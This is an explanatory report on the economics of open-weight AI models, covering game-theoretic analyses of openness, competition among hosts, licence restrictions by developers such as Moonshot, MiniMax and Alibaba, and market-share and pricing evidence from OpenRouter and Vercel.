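When learning is much weaker, between about 0.050 and 0.066 in the same example, the subsidy moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest. Both developers, the shop and its users all gain, but Xu and colleagues have not shown that the gains exceed the public cost. They suggest studying subsidies with conditions on both price and openness, since a developer restricted on only one could adjust the other.

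The incumbent might also buy the shop. The merged company charges itself no fee and has no reason to restrict openness, but in the basic version it must use the incumbent's model in both years. In the main example, a merger raises welfare only if k is above about 0.18. When learning is weaker than that, the shop loses too much by giving up an entrant's model that would have been easier to adapt. The loss is smaller if the merged company is allowed to use the entrant's model for some of its work.

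### Why stronger models tend to stay closed

Xu and colleagues assume that competing models are equally capable, so their game can't explain why a leader and a laggard behave differently. Qiu and colleagues make capability the central variable, but their game has only one developer, along with a deployer and a regulator.

The developer starts with a model of performance α0 and chooses its openness, ω, between 0 and 1. The deployer then improves performance to α1, and the product earns revenue equal to α1. The developer's payoff is:

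**(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × α1 − α0 × ω − c × α1 × (1 − ω) − p**

The developer can claim a share δ of the revenue from a closed model. As it opens the model, it loses that income but gains reputation at a rate of ε. Preparing the model for release, including documentation and safety work, costs α0 × ω, which rises with both performance and openness. Running the model costs c per unit of performance, and this cost shifts to the deployer as openness rises. The developer pays a penalty p only if ω is below the regulator's threshold θ.

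The deployer's payoff is:

**(1 − δ(1 − ω)) × α1 − (α1 − α0)² / ω − c × α1 × ω**

The deployer keeps the revenue that the developer doesn't claim, and pays for improvements and its share of the running costs. The improvement cost is divided by the model's openness, ω, so a nearly closed model is almost impossible to improve. The deployer's best choice is α1 = α0 + ω × (1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2.

Suppose δ and ε are both 0.5, c is 0.1 and there is no penalty. A weak model starts at α0 = 0.2. If the developer opens it fully, the deployer raises its performance to 0.65, and the developer gets 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.2, which is 0.125. At an openness of 0.1, performance reaches only 0.227 and the developer gets 0.073. The results for a strong model, with α0 = 1, are very different:

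| Starting performance (α0) | Payoff almost closed (ω near 0) | Payoff at ω = 0.1 | Payoff fully open (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.073 | **0.125** |
| 1.0 | **0.400** | 0.321 | −0.275 |

With these numbers, the developer prefers full openness if α0 is below 0.25 and staying closed if it is above. The deployer adds 0.45 to a fully open model's performance, whatever its starting point. That more than triples the weak model's performance but improves the strong model's by less than half, and the developer already earns plenty from the strong model when it is closed.

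The result depends heavily on the cost of release, α0 × ω. Without it, a fully open strong model would earn its developer 0.725, compared with 0.4 when closed. The developer would then stay closed only if reputation were worth less than about 0.28 per unit of performance, instead of 0.5 with the cost included. A value that low is plausible because goodwill rarely earns a developer as much as customers do, but it is an assumption that the game doesn't test.

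The example also fixes δ at one half, whereas in the full game the two companies bargain over it before the developer chooses how open to be. In the full game, strong models still tend to stay closed, and a weak model with little reputation to gain is still often partly open, because few deployers would adopt it at full cost.

### What a penalty for closed models can achieve

Suppose the regulator penalises any developer whose openness is below 0.3. If δ stays at one half, the developer of the strong model gets 0.4 before any penalty by staying closed and 0.17 by complying, so it complies once the penalty exceeds 0.23. The deployer's payoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.65, but their combined payoff falls slightly.

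A threshold of 0.6 is too strict to achieve even that, because complying would leave the developer with a small loss of about 0.04. The developer stays closed and pays the penalty if it is below 0.4, and withdraws the model if it is above 0.4.

With weak models, regulation can help both companies. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, α0 is 0.1 and the developer keeps its model almost closed without regulation. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, it complies. Performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27, the developer's payoff from 0.048 to 0.058, and the deployer's from 0.048 to 0.109. Under the penalty, the deployer concedes a much larger share of the closed revenue, which makes openness worthwhile for the developer. The deployer still gains because the model is much easier to improve.

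Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust their definition of openness and their penalties based on how capable models are. That would be difficult because a model may be strong at programming and weak at medicine, and the regulator would have to choose one measure of capability.

### How the predictions compare with actual releases

Many companies keep their best model closed and release a weaker one openly. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025 while its flagship models stayed closed, and Google has long offered smaller open models beside its closed ones. Meta let anyone download Llama through 2025, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark only in its own apps and through an API.

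Qiu and colleagues similarly found that developers tended to keep more components closed in models that scored higher in head-to-head user ratings. The researchers behind Pythia, a weak model, published everything, while OpenAI kept 82% of GPT-4's components closed and Google 92% of Gemini's. There were some exceptions. Google's PaLM, for example, was entirely closed but scored below the half-open DBRX. In a separate comparison of test scores, closed models led open-weight ones by several months, although the comparison counted Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 as closed even though anyone could download them.

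However, a model's strength has to be measured relative to its competitors. The game treats α0 as an absolute level, which implies that developers will close their models as the technology improves, but they haven't. DeepSeek released V3 openly in December 2024, although it outscored GPT-4, a closed model from 2023, by 87% to 82% on a standard multiple-choice exam. Performance that commands a high price one year may earn little two years later, when several companies can match it. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) supports the relative measure by citing work by Habibi, which suggests that the incentive to open a model may weaken as its quality approaches the frontier.

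Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a prominent exception even to the relative version. When it was released, it scored close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in independent tests, though the strongest closed models kept an advantage on some tasks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations of capability across models. A closed model is still more profitable when it is stronger, but some developers near the front evidently have other reasons to release theirs.

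Developers may also open a model to improve their next one. Jamison and Yu used data from Hugging Face to estimate how much openness increases adoption, and concluded that its immediate benefits cover less than half of its costs. They argue that the rest is covered by what a developer learns from other people's applications and can use in its next model. But they inferred this long-term value, rather than observing it, by assuming that developers had chosen sensibly how open to be. If a developer opened a model for publicity, or because a government was paying, they could have mistaken that motive for expected learning.

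Neither game can show whether competition lowers safety standards. In Qiu and colleagues' game, safety work is part of the fixed cost of releasing a model, so the developer can't save money by doing less of it. Xu and colleagues leave safety out of their welfare calculations, so a mandate that raises welfare in their game could still be a bad idea.

Both games also reduce openness to one number. That may be adequate for adaptation costs, since a good fine-tuning API with clear documentation might save a shop as much work as downloading the weights would. For safety, the two are very different, because a developer can cut off an API customer but not someone who has the weights.

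Xu and colleagues leave out competition among hosts, which is the most important omission for the business of open models. They assume that the shop buys access from the developer, but in their main real-world case, Alibaba gets no fee from customers who run Qwen elsewhere. Harvest combines the most open model with the highest price. With downloadable weights, a developer can do that only if customers have some reason not to buy the same model for less elsewhere.

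## Competing hosts, restrictive licences and withdrawn weights

A host that downloads an open-weight model pays to run it but not to train it. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens to run, and its developer wants to charge $5 and put the other $3 towards its next model. One host can charge $4 and still make a good profit, another can charge $3, and the price drops towards $2. The developer can match that price without losing money on any request, but it can't recover what it spent on training. Economists call this free-riding, because the hosts profit from work they didn't help to pay for.

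Some developers put up with it. Others now require hosts to sign contracts, or keep their best weights to themselves.

### Why the same model sells at different prices

Hosts of the same open-weight model can differ in speed and accuracy as well as price, so customers may have reason not to choose the cheapest. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, tested six open-weight models through a service that connects customers to many hosts, choosing which host received each request. For the same model, prices differed between hosts by a factor of up to 8.8, and waiting times by a factor of up to 68. On a small set of multi-step maths problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 40% right at one of its 11 hosts and 75% at another.

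More expensive hosts tended to answer faster in all 21 of the larger comparisons, with a median correlation of −0.61 between price and waiting time. But price had almost no relation to accuracy (+0.05) or to how reliably the host was available (0.00).

Hosts can differ this much because the weights are only part of the service. A host may store each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but can make the answers worse. It may also process requests in large batches, which uses its chips more efficiently but can make each customer wait longer. Some faults affect only one kind of work. For example, one host's copy of Llama 3.3 70B performed almost normally on general knowledge but much worse than normal on multi-step reasoning.

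Customers can save a lot by testing hosts. A study by He and colleagues looked for the cheapest host that was available more than 90% of the time and came within five points of the best accuracy. That host cost a median of 50% less than the most expensive one. Without those requirements, the cheapest host fell short on accuracy in 5 of 18 combinations of model and task. The right choice also changed over the following six weeks, mostly because hosts became unavailable, recovered or left the market.

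Few shoe shops will do this much testing, so a host with a good reputation can charge more than its costs. The developer usually has the best reputation, because customers expect it to know how to run its own model. Free-riding pushes prices down, but more slowly and by less than the $2 example suggests.

### Kimi K3 and the shortage of chips

Other hosts can also supply computing capacity that the developer lacks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on July 16, 2026, and within days it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of capacity. It loses nothing when another host serves a customer it would have turned away. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says that releasing a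 model's weights lets these developers "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built.

Other hosts also reach customers that Moonshot can't. Some companies won't send sensitive data to a system that a Chinese company controls, and large ones tend to buy models through the big American clouds. According to the blog Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company released the weights of later ones.

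Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, eleven days after the launch. Until then it was the only seller, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* notes that the output price was nearly four times the $4 it charged for K2.6. Those eleven days can't have recovered much of the training cost, especially since new subscriptions were closed for most of that time, but they brought customers and press attention to Moonshot's own service first. The company followed the same order with its next flagship, K3.1 Pro, which it launched on October 23. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on November 5.

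### What the K3 licence requires of hosts

Kimi K2 was released in July 2025 under a licence with one unusual condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. K3's licence keeps that condition and adds a more important one for companies that sell access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Amazon chose the same threshold for Ergo four months later.

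Moonshot AI defines such a business as one whose customers have "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A shoe shop's support assistant doesn't count, because the model is embedded in a single feature. A company that only passes requests to someone else's copy of the model doesn't count either. Companies of any size can use K3 internally without asking permission.

The threshold covers all of a company's revenue, so Microsoft would need an agreement before earning anything from K3. Interconnected calls the figure "comically low" and expects it to affect almost every cloud platform that resells models. The hardware to run K3 costs around $1 million, according to a Hugging Face user who complained that no company below the threshold could run it. A company with $15 million in revenue could probably find the money, but a host that small could not serve enough customers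 to force other hosts to lower their prices.

The licence also gives customers a reason to prefer hosts that have signed. Its conditions don't apply to anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot or one of its "certified inference partners", so a very large product can leave out the "Kimi K3" label by buying from a certified host. (The contracts have a drawback for Moonshot, because they give American regulators a business relationship to restrict, which a plain download may not.)

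### Matching prices and a share of the revenue

On the day the weights came out, seven hosts were already selling K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). A month later, Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*, an analysis by Tencent's technology news service, counted at least ten hosts. Their prices were still unusually close, though a few, such as DigitalOcean, charged slightly less.

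This is surprising for an open-weight model. In He and colleagues' study, the most expensive host charged at least 1.5 times as much as the cheapest in every comparison. K3's hosts pay different prices for chips and run different software, so their costs presumably vary. Wallstreetcn found no proof that Moonshot had told them what to charge.

Payments to Moonshot would explain part of the pattern. In August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Some smaller clouds had already signed similar agreements on undisclosed terms. A host paying the full 30% would have to charge $10 to break even on requests that cost $7 to run, because $3 would go to Moonshot. This would raise its break-even price by 43%.

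It wouldn't make prices identical, though, because an efficient host could still undercut an inefficient one. Hosts may have copied the official price on the first day because they had no better basis for setting their own, or seen no reason to discount a model in high demand. The matching prices suggest that K3's hosts are not competing as freely as the hosts of earlier open models, but they don't show how much Moonshot receives.

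A developer could plausibly earn more from a sale by another host than from one of its own. At $3 and $15, a million exchanges like the shoe shop's cost $7,500, compared with $2,100 on Ergo. A 30% share of the $7,500 would give Moonshot $2,250 without running any chips itself. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, kept 24.6% of the revenue from its API and open platform in the first half of 2026 after the cost of providing the service, according to Bamboo Works. At that margin, Moonshot would keep only $1,845 if it served the shop itself, though its real margin may well be higher because K3 is priced higher than most Chinese models.

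The large clouds are harder to charge than the small ones. The Jerusalem Post lists the revenue split, access to data and the auditing of token counts as unresolved in the talks, which were at an early stage. Wallstreetcn gives the example of a bank that signs a discounted cloud contract worth tens of millions of dollars and covering a dozen AI products. Moonshot and the cloud company would have to agree how much of that money K3 earned. Moonshot would need usage records to check the figure, but the cloud company has to protect its customers' data.

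Moonshot's bargaining position also depends on its model being better than its rivals'. Wallstreetcn treats 30% as the most a developer can ask for while its model is ahead, and expects hosts to resist once a similar model is available on freer terms. Tencent has an interest in that conclusion because it makes one of the freer models, but the reasoning is sound, because the hosts already have the chips and the customers and can run another model on the same machines.

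### MiniMax withholds M2.7, then releases it

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, has changed its terms more often than Moonshot. It released M2 in October 2025 and M2.5 in February 2026 under permissive licences. On March 18, 2026, two months after listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, it launched M2.7 without releasing the weights. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026) reported that M2.7 was the company's first proprietary model.

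Other accounts describe M2.7 as an open-weight model with a restrictive licence. Each description was accurate at a different time. MiniMax put the weights on Hugging Face on April 11, according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026), so it withheld them for 24 days.

M2.7's licence allowed free use only for non-commercial purposes, and anyone who wanted to make money with the model needed written permission. Users protested on the model's MiniMax page, where several pointed to a more generous draft licence that the company had posted six hours before the release. Ryan Lee of MiniMax replied that some of his colleagues had not wanted to release the model at all, and that this licence was the best he could get.

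Lee's explanation was more about quality than lost revenue. Lee wrote that hosts had compressed earlier models too heavily, set them up wrongly or quietly substituted something else, and that disappointed customers blamed MiniMax. Measurements by He and colleagues make the complaint believable. But the licence went much further than the complaint required, since it also covered companies that only wanted the model for their own products. One user suggested that MiniMax enforce its trademark instead, so that only hosts that met its standards could use the name. Money was clearly part of the reason too, since Lee also said the company was looking for a balance between open-source values and "business sustainability".

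MiniMax relaxed its licence terms for its next model, M3. A company now needs permission only if its products that use M3 earn more than $20 million a year. Companies below that threshold must send a single email, and every commercial user must display the words "Built with MiniMax M3".

MiniMax offers another model, H3, worldwide through its API but limits the open weights in some regions. The company says it cannot ensure content safety and copyright compliance on copies that other people run, a reason unrelated to hosts' profits.

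### Who has to ask permission

Llama had a restrictive licence before any of these models. According to IntuitionLabs' *open weight ai model licenses*, Llama 4's terms require a company with more than 700 million monthly users to request a licence from Meta. This was probably aimed at Meta's largest competitors, since few other companies have that many users. Even so, Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability. By then Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba all offered serious alternatives, and even a small restriction could lead a customer to choose one of them.

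Google released earlier Gemma models under its own licence but has since moved to freer terms, releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Llama still had its custom licence in mid-2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

The table compares the terms for a company that wants to sell access to a model with those for the shoe shop, which only wants to use one in its support assistant.

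| Model | Hosts that need the developer's approval | Can the shop use it without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Those with over 700 million monthly users | Yes |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All commercial hosts | No |
| MiniMax M3 | Those earning over $20m a year from products that use it | Yes, after sending a notice |
| Kimi K3 | Those with over $20m in group revenue in 12 months | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Those with over $50m in revenue in 12 months | Yes |
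| GLM-5.3 | Those with over $10bn in group revenue in 12 months | Yes |
| Gemma 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | Yes |

GLM-5.3 requires a different kind of approval from the others. Wallstreetcn reports that the largest clouds must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially, and interprets this as a way for Z.ai to control how they run it rather than to charge a fee. Z.ai released some earlier GLM models under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0.

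Developers tend to attach conditions to their large models and release the small ones freely. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, under Apache 2.0. In December 2025, Mistral released two programming models, the smaller under Apache 2.0 and the larger under a public licence that excluded companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Few people pay a host to run a model that fits on their own laptop, so developers have little revenue to protect by restricting the small ones.

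### Meta and Alibaba keep their best models back

Some developers have gone further and withheld the weights of their newest models. When Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, it published neither the weights nor a technical paper. Meta had never depended on selling access to Llama, so free-riding by hosts does not explain the decision well. AI Central argues that Meta's departure did little harm to the supply of open models because five other major developers were already releasing competitive ones.

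Alibaba had a clearer commercial reason to withhold its best models. According to AI Central, the company said in April 2026 that it would keep releasing models in "developer-friendly sizes" but reserve the most capable ones for paying customers. If Alibaba's cloud is the only place to run a model, no other host can offer that model for less.

This policy didn't last long. By August Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters. But unlike the paid version that Alibaba hosts, the downloadable version handles only text and can't take in a million tokens at once, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Its licence requires a separate agreement with large hosts and with large companies that sell AI assistants for programming or office work. The Jerusalem Post reports that Alibaba, like Moonshot, is seeking a share of major users' revenue.

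Alibaba first tried to be the only host of its best models, then decided to charge other hosts. Extending the charge to assistants matters because the companies that make them are deployers. If other developers copy the clause, a start-up that builds a successful product on a free model could owe the model's developer money once it grows.

### What Z.ai and MiniMax earn

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish accounts. The accounts give an unusually clear view of the finances of companies that release weights without a large cloud or advertising business to pay for developing them.

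| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954m yuan (about $135m) | $116.6m |
| Share from API and platform services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Gross margin | 26% | 18% |
| Loss | 2,072m yuan (about $290m) | $358.0m |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of providing the service, but not research and other overheads. MiniMax's platform figure includes services for businesses as well as its API.

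Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, used to earn most of its revenue from sources other than its API and open platform. Its clients are mainly institutions, and many have the models installed on their own machines, according to South China Morning Post's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say* (2026). The API and open platform brought in 190 million yuan in 2025, about a quarter of total revenue, CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports. In the first half of 2026 they brought in 825 million yuan, 28 times as much as a year earlier.

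The new API business is less profitable than installing models on clients' machines. Z.ai's gross margin on installed models was 48.8% in 2025, about twice the 24.6% it later made on the API. Installation involves work specific to each client, whereas any host with the weights can offer an API. But the API margin has risen from around zero a year earlier, and Bamboo Works reports that Z.ai cut its inference cost per token by 80% in the first half of 2026. The company has so far cut its costs faster than competition has lowered its prices.

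Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in those six months, more than twice its revenue. To cover that spending from API sales alone, at the same margin, it would have to increase those sales about tenfold.

MiniMax has a second source of income that other hosts can't take. It made $42.6 million from consumer apps through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to TechNode (2026). People who pay for its video generator are buying an app, and they may not know or care which model it runs on. But the apps are growing more slowly than the platform business, whose revenue rose eightfold year on year, from $9.2 million to $73.9 million. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) reports a gross profit of only $20.8 million, far less than its losses.

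Neither company's losses prove that releasing weights was a mistake. They come mostly from research spending, which a closed developer has to pay for as well. Both companies also sell models whose weights they have kept, at least for a time, so their API revenue doesn't all come from open models. The most useful number would be what other hosts earn from GLM and MiniMax models, and nobody publishes it. (Moonshot has not listed yet. It sells subscriptions and API access, and its revenue was still smaller than Z.ai's when The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* appeared.)

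### Openness as a way into the market

CIW argues that Chinese developers used open releases to gain users and will make money from those users by closing their models. Moonshot's history fits the first half of this argument well. Hardly anyone noticed its closed model, but its free ones found an audience among programmers. With K3, it raised its prices and began charging hosts. MiniMax closed M2.7 soon after it had shareholders to satisfy.

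Charging the largest users has so far proved easier to sustain than closing the model. MiniMax published M2.7 after 24 days and eased its terms with M3, and Alibaba released a flagship model a few months after saying it would keep its best models for paying customers. Both companies seem to have either found that they still needed the benefits of open releases or feared losing users to developers that kept releasing models.

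Even this may not work for long, because other developers still ask for nothing. DeepSeek publishes V4 Pro under the MIT licence. Tencent's Hy4 preview and Step 3.7 Flash, from the Chinese developer StepFun, use Apache 2.0. A host that dislikes Moonshot's terms can offer these models instead, and will if its customers don't mind the difference. New developers will also keep appearing, with no users to lose and good reason to give their models away. Free models could therefore remain plentiful even if each developer starts charging once it is well known.

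Developers that start charging also have to compete with their own earlier releases. Any host can still sell access to MiniMax's M2.5 without the company's permission, so MiniMax can charge for M3 only what customers think the improvement is worth.

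## Effects of open releases on market share and prices

Open-weight models now handle a large share of the tokens on two marketplaces that track them, but they earn a much smaller share of the revenue. Use of closed models has kept growing, and closed developers have seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software makers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. It publishes each model's prices and token counts, so researchers can compare open and closed models.

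### Tokens, revenue, downloads and profit

A model can do well by one measure and badly by another. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily figures from OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took 96% of the revenue, because they cost about six times as much per token. (That summer the averages were $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a factor of eight.)

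Token counts overstate the use of wordy models. On one standard set of tests, Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens, while the median for other models was 63 million, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. A shop that switched its support assistant from a typical model to K3 might use twice as many output tokens to answer the same customers.

The revenue figures show what customers pay for a model, but not which companies receive the money. Open models brought in 4% of revenue, but their developers received less than that because other companies also host the models and charge for them. Nagle and Yue counted 16 hosts selling DeepSeek-V3, for example.

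Downloads are the weakest measure of commercial success. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while an automated testing system may download the same file every night. None of these studies measures profit, and a company's sales can grow fast while it makes large losses, as at Z.ai and MiniMax.

### How Nagle and Yue reached $24.8 billion

Test scores didn't seem to justify the price of closed models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, open models' average score, weighted by use, was about 90% of the closed models'. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's score in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. Yet an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed one with a similar price and similar scores. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests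 and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

Nagle and Yue then calculated how much customers would have saved by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a given test and cost less. If they found one, they repriced all of the closed model's tokens at the open model's rate. Otherwise, they left the bill unchanged. They repeated this with four tests and three ways of choosing among several suitable open models. The total bill fell by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%.

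To calculate the saving across the whole market, they used a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. They estimated from it that customers would spend $35.1 billion on model APIs in 2025. A saving of 70.6% on that spending would be $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market's size and of the saving gave results from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The calculation assumes that prices would stay the same, which is unrealistic for such a large shift. If closed developers lost most of their traffic, they would probably cut their prices, and the hosts of open models might run short of chips. The calculation also uses the lowest price that any host charged, although He and colleagues found that the cheapest host sometimes gave noticeably less accurate answers. This second problem is probably minor, because Nagle and Yue got similar results with the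 median price.

Some of the $24.8 billion saving doesn't require open models, since customers could have switched to newer and cheaper closed ones. Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models had disappeared and their users had bought the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would have paid only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more in total. The figure is small partly because few people used open models, and partly because good, cheap closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite were available.

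### Why customers may be right not to switch

Nagle and Yue don't conclude that customers who pay more for a closed model are irrational. A closed model may be more reliable or invent fewer facts in ways that the tests miss. A company may want a large supplier that it can hold responsible if something goes wrong, or it may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model. A customer who stays for such reasons isn't wasting the price difference.

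Other customers stay with closed models because they are mistaken about open ones or haven't considered them. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could read requests to a Chinese model even when it ran on the organisation's own machines. Better information could save these customers money, but the study can't show how much of the $24.8 billion is theirs.

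Whether a customer switches also depends on the size of its bill. Suppose the shoe shop pays $2,300 a year for a million exchanges and could save 70%, or $1,610, by switching. Paying a programmer to test the new model for two weeks would cost more than that. The start-up Lindy had a much larger bill, and reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

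Customers also seem to choose models by task. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed OpenRouter's own records of more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic. More than half of open-model use was for role-play and storytelling, while programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's models. A weak line in a story does little harm, but a programmer can lose an hour to a bug, and that hour is worth far more than the price of the tokens.

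### Why two estimates of price sensitivity disagree

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use associated with a 1% change in price. Aubakirova and colleagues compared the prices and use of all the models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used public data from the same marketplace and estimated an elasticity of −1.11, meaning a 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more use.

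The estimates differ because the first compares different models, and expensive models tend to be better. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1.94 per million tokens and was among the most popular models, while an old, small Qwen model cost $0.05 and had hardly any users. Customers may care a lot about price and still choose Claude because it is better, so the difference in quality hides the effect of price.

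Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that sold the same open model on the same day, so differences in model quality couldn't distort the result. Without the adjustment for which model each host sold, the elasticity shrank from about −1.1 to −0.55.

But their estimate mostly measures how readily customers move between hosts. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 billion tokens of a model, and one cuts its price by 10% and sells 111 billion. If 9 billion of the extra tokens came from the other host, total use rose by only 1%. OpenRouter's software also chooses a host for customers who don't name one, partly by price, so it accounts for some of the measured response. Demirer and colleagues therefore think that total use responds much less to price in the short run, though years of falling prices could still increase it greatly.

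Neither figure measures how many customers leave a closed model when a cheap open one appears. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* comes closer, because it compares different models but adjusts for their capability, speed and other features. If two models are otherwise alike, its main estimates imply:

**sales of A ÷ sales of B = e^(2.74 × d) × (price of A ÷ price of B)^(−0.69)**

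Here d is A's lead in capability, measured in standard deviations across models. At equal prices, a lead of one standard deviation means A sells about 15 times as many tokens as B. Halving B's price would increase its sales relative to A's by only about 60%, so B would have to charge about 1/53 of A's price to sell as many tokens.

The same formula suggests why open models have gained so much market share. When the best open model was 0.76 standard deviations behind the best model, it had to be about 20 times cheaper to sell equally well. When the gap later narrowed to 0.39, it had to be only about five times cheaper, and many open models already were. These ratios are probably too high, because expensive models may have advantages that the tests miss, which would mean customers are more sensitive to price than the estimate suggests.

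### Market share through 2026

On OpenRouter, the share of tokens going to open models rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, according to Demirer and colleagues. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, such as the cheap programming model Grok Code Fast 1. A closed developer can therefore win back customers by selling a cheap model.

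These figures are uncertain. Nagle and Yue put the open share between 15% and 30% throughout the summer when Demirer and colleagues found it peaked at 45%. Aubakirova and colleagues, in OpenRouter's own study, put it at about a third in late 2025. All three teams used the same marketplace, so they probably classified models or treated free use differently.

The increase in 2026 was too large for such differences to explain. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reported that open models handled 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week in the middle of the year, excluding tokens that the data did not assign to a named open or closed model. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reported that Chinese open models alone had passed 50% of OpenRouter's use by then, and estimated that the shift to cheaper tokens had reduced OpenRouter's income per token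 by about 60%.

At Vercel, open models' share of spending rose later than their share of tokens. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reported that open models accounted for 11% of tokens in April and 29% in June, but less than 4% of spending in June. In July they reached 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume cost per token falls*. These shares imply that a token from an open model cost about a tenth as much as one from a closed model in June and a little over a sixth as much in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that open models' share of tokens reached a record 62% on August 22.

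Meanwhile, customers used closed models more than ever. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* gives weekly estimates for OpenRouter that separate the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from everything else:

| Week beginning | Closed models of the four companies | Everything else | Share of the four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.34 trillion tokens | 0.19 trillion | 64% |
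| January 19, 2026 | 4.61 trillion | 2.88 trillion | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 13.19 trillion | 44.81 trillion | 23% |

Use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, while their share fell from 62% to 23%. Since use of the closed models didn't fall, most of the growth in other models must have come from new work or new customers. Use of the closed models might have grown faster without open competition, but these figures can't show how much faster.

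### What OpenRouter leaves out

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter accounts for about 0.3% to 1% of the market for model APIs. Microsoft's Azure cloud handled 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled in the year up to early December.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that many are start-ups and makers of programming tools that chose the service because it makes switching models easy. Demirer and colleagues found in Azure's records that more than half of companies used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one model. An open model that spreads quickly on OpenRouter may therefore take much longer to be adopted by a bank.

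The missing data could bias the open share in either direction. OpenRouter's data leaves out a lot of closed use, because it doesn't include people who use ChatGPT's own app or large companies with contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. It also leaves out every company that runs an open model on its own machines. Nagle and Yue argue that the missing closed use has the larger effect, because people who join OpenRouter are already interested in trying alternatives. That is plausible, but nobody has counted the models running privately. Tunguz, who reported the 69.1% figure, thinks that open models are still only a fraction of overall inference.

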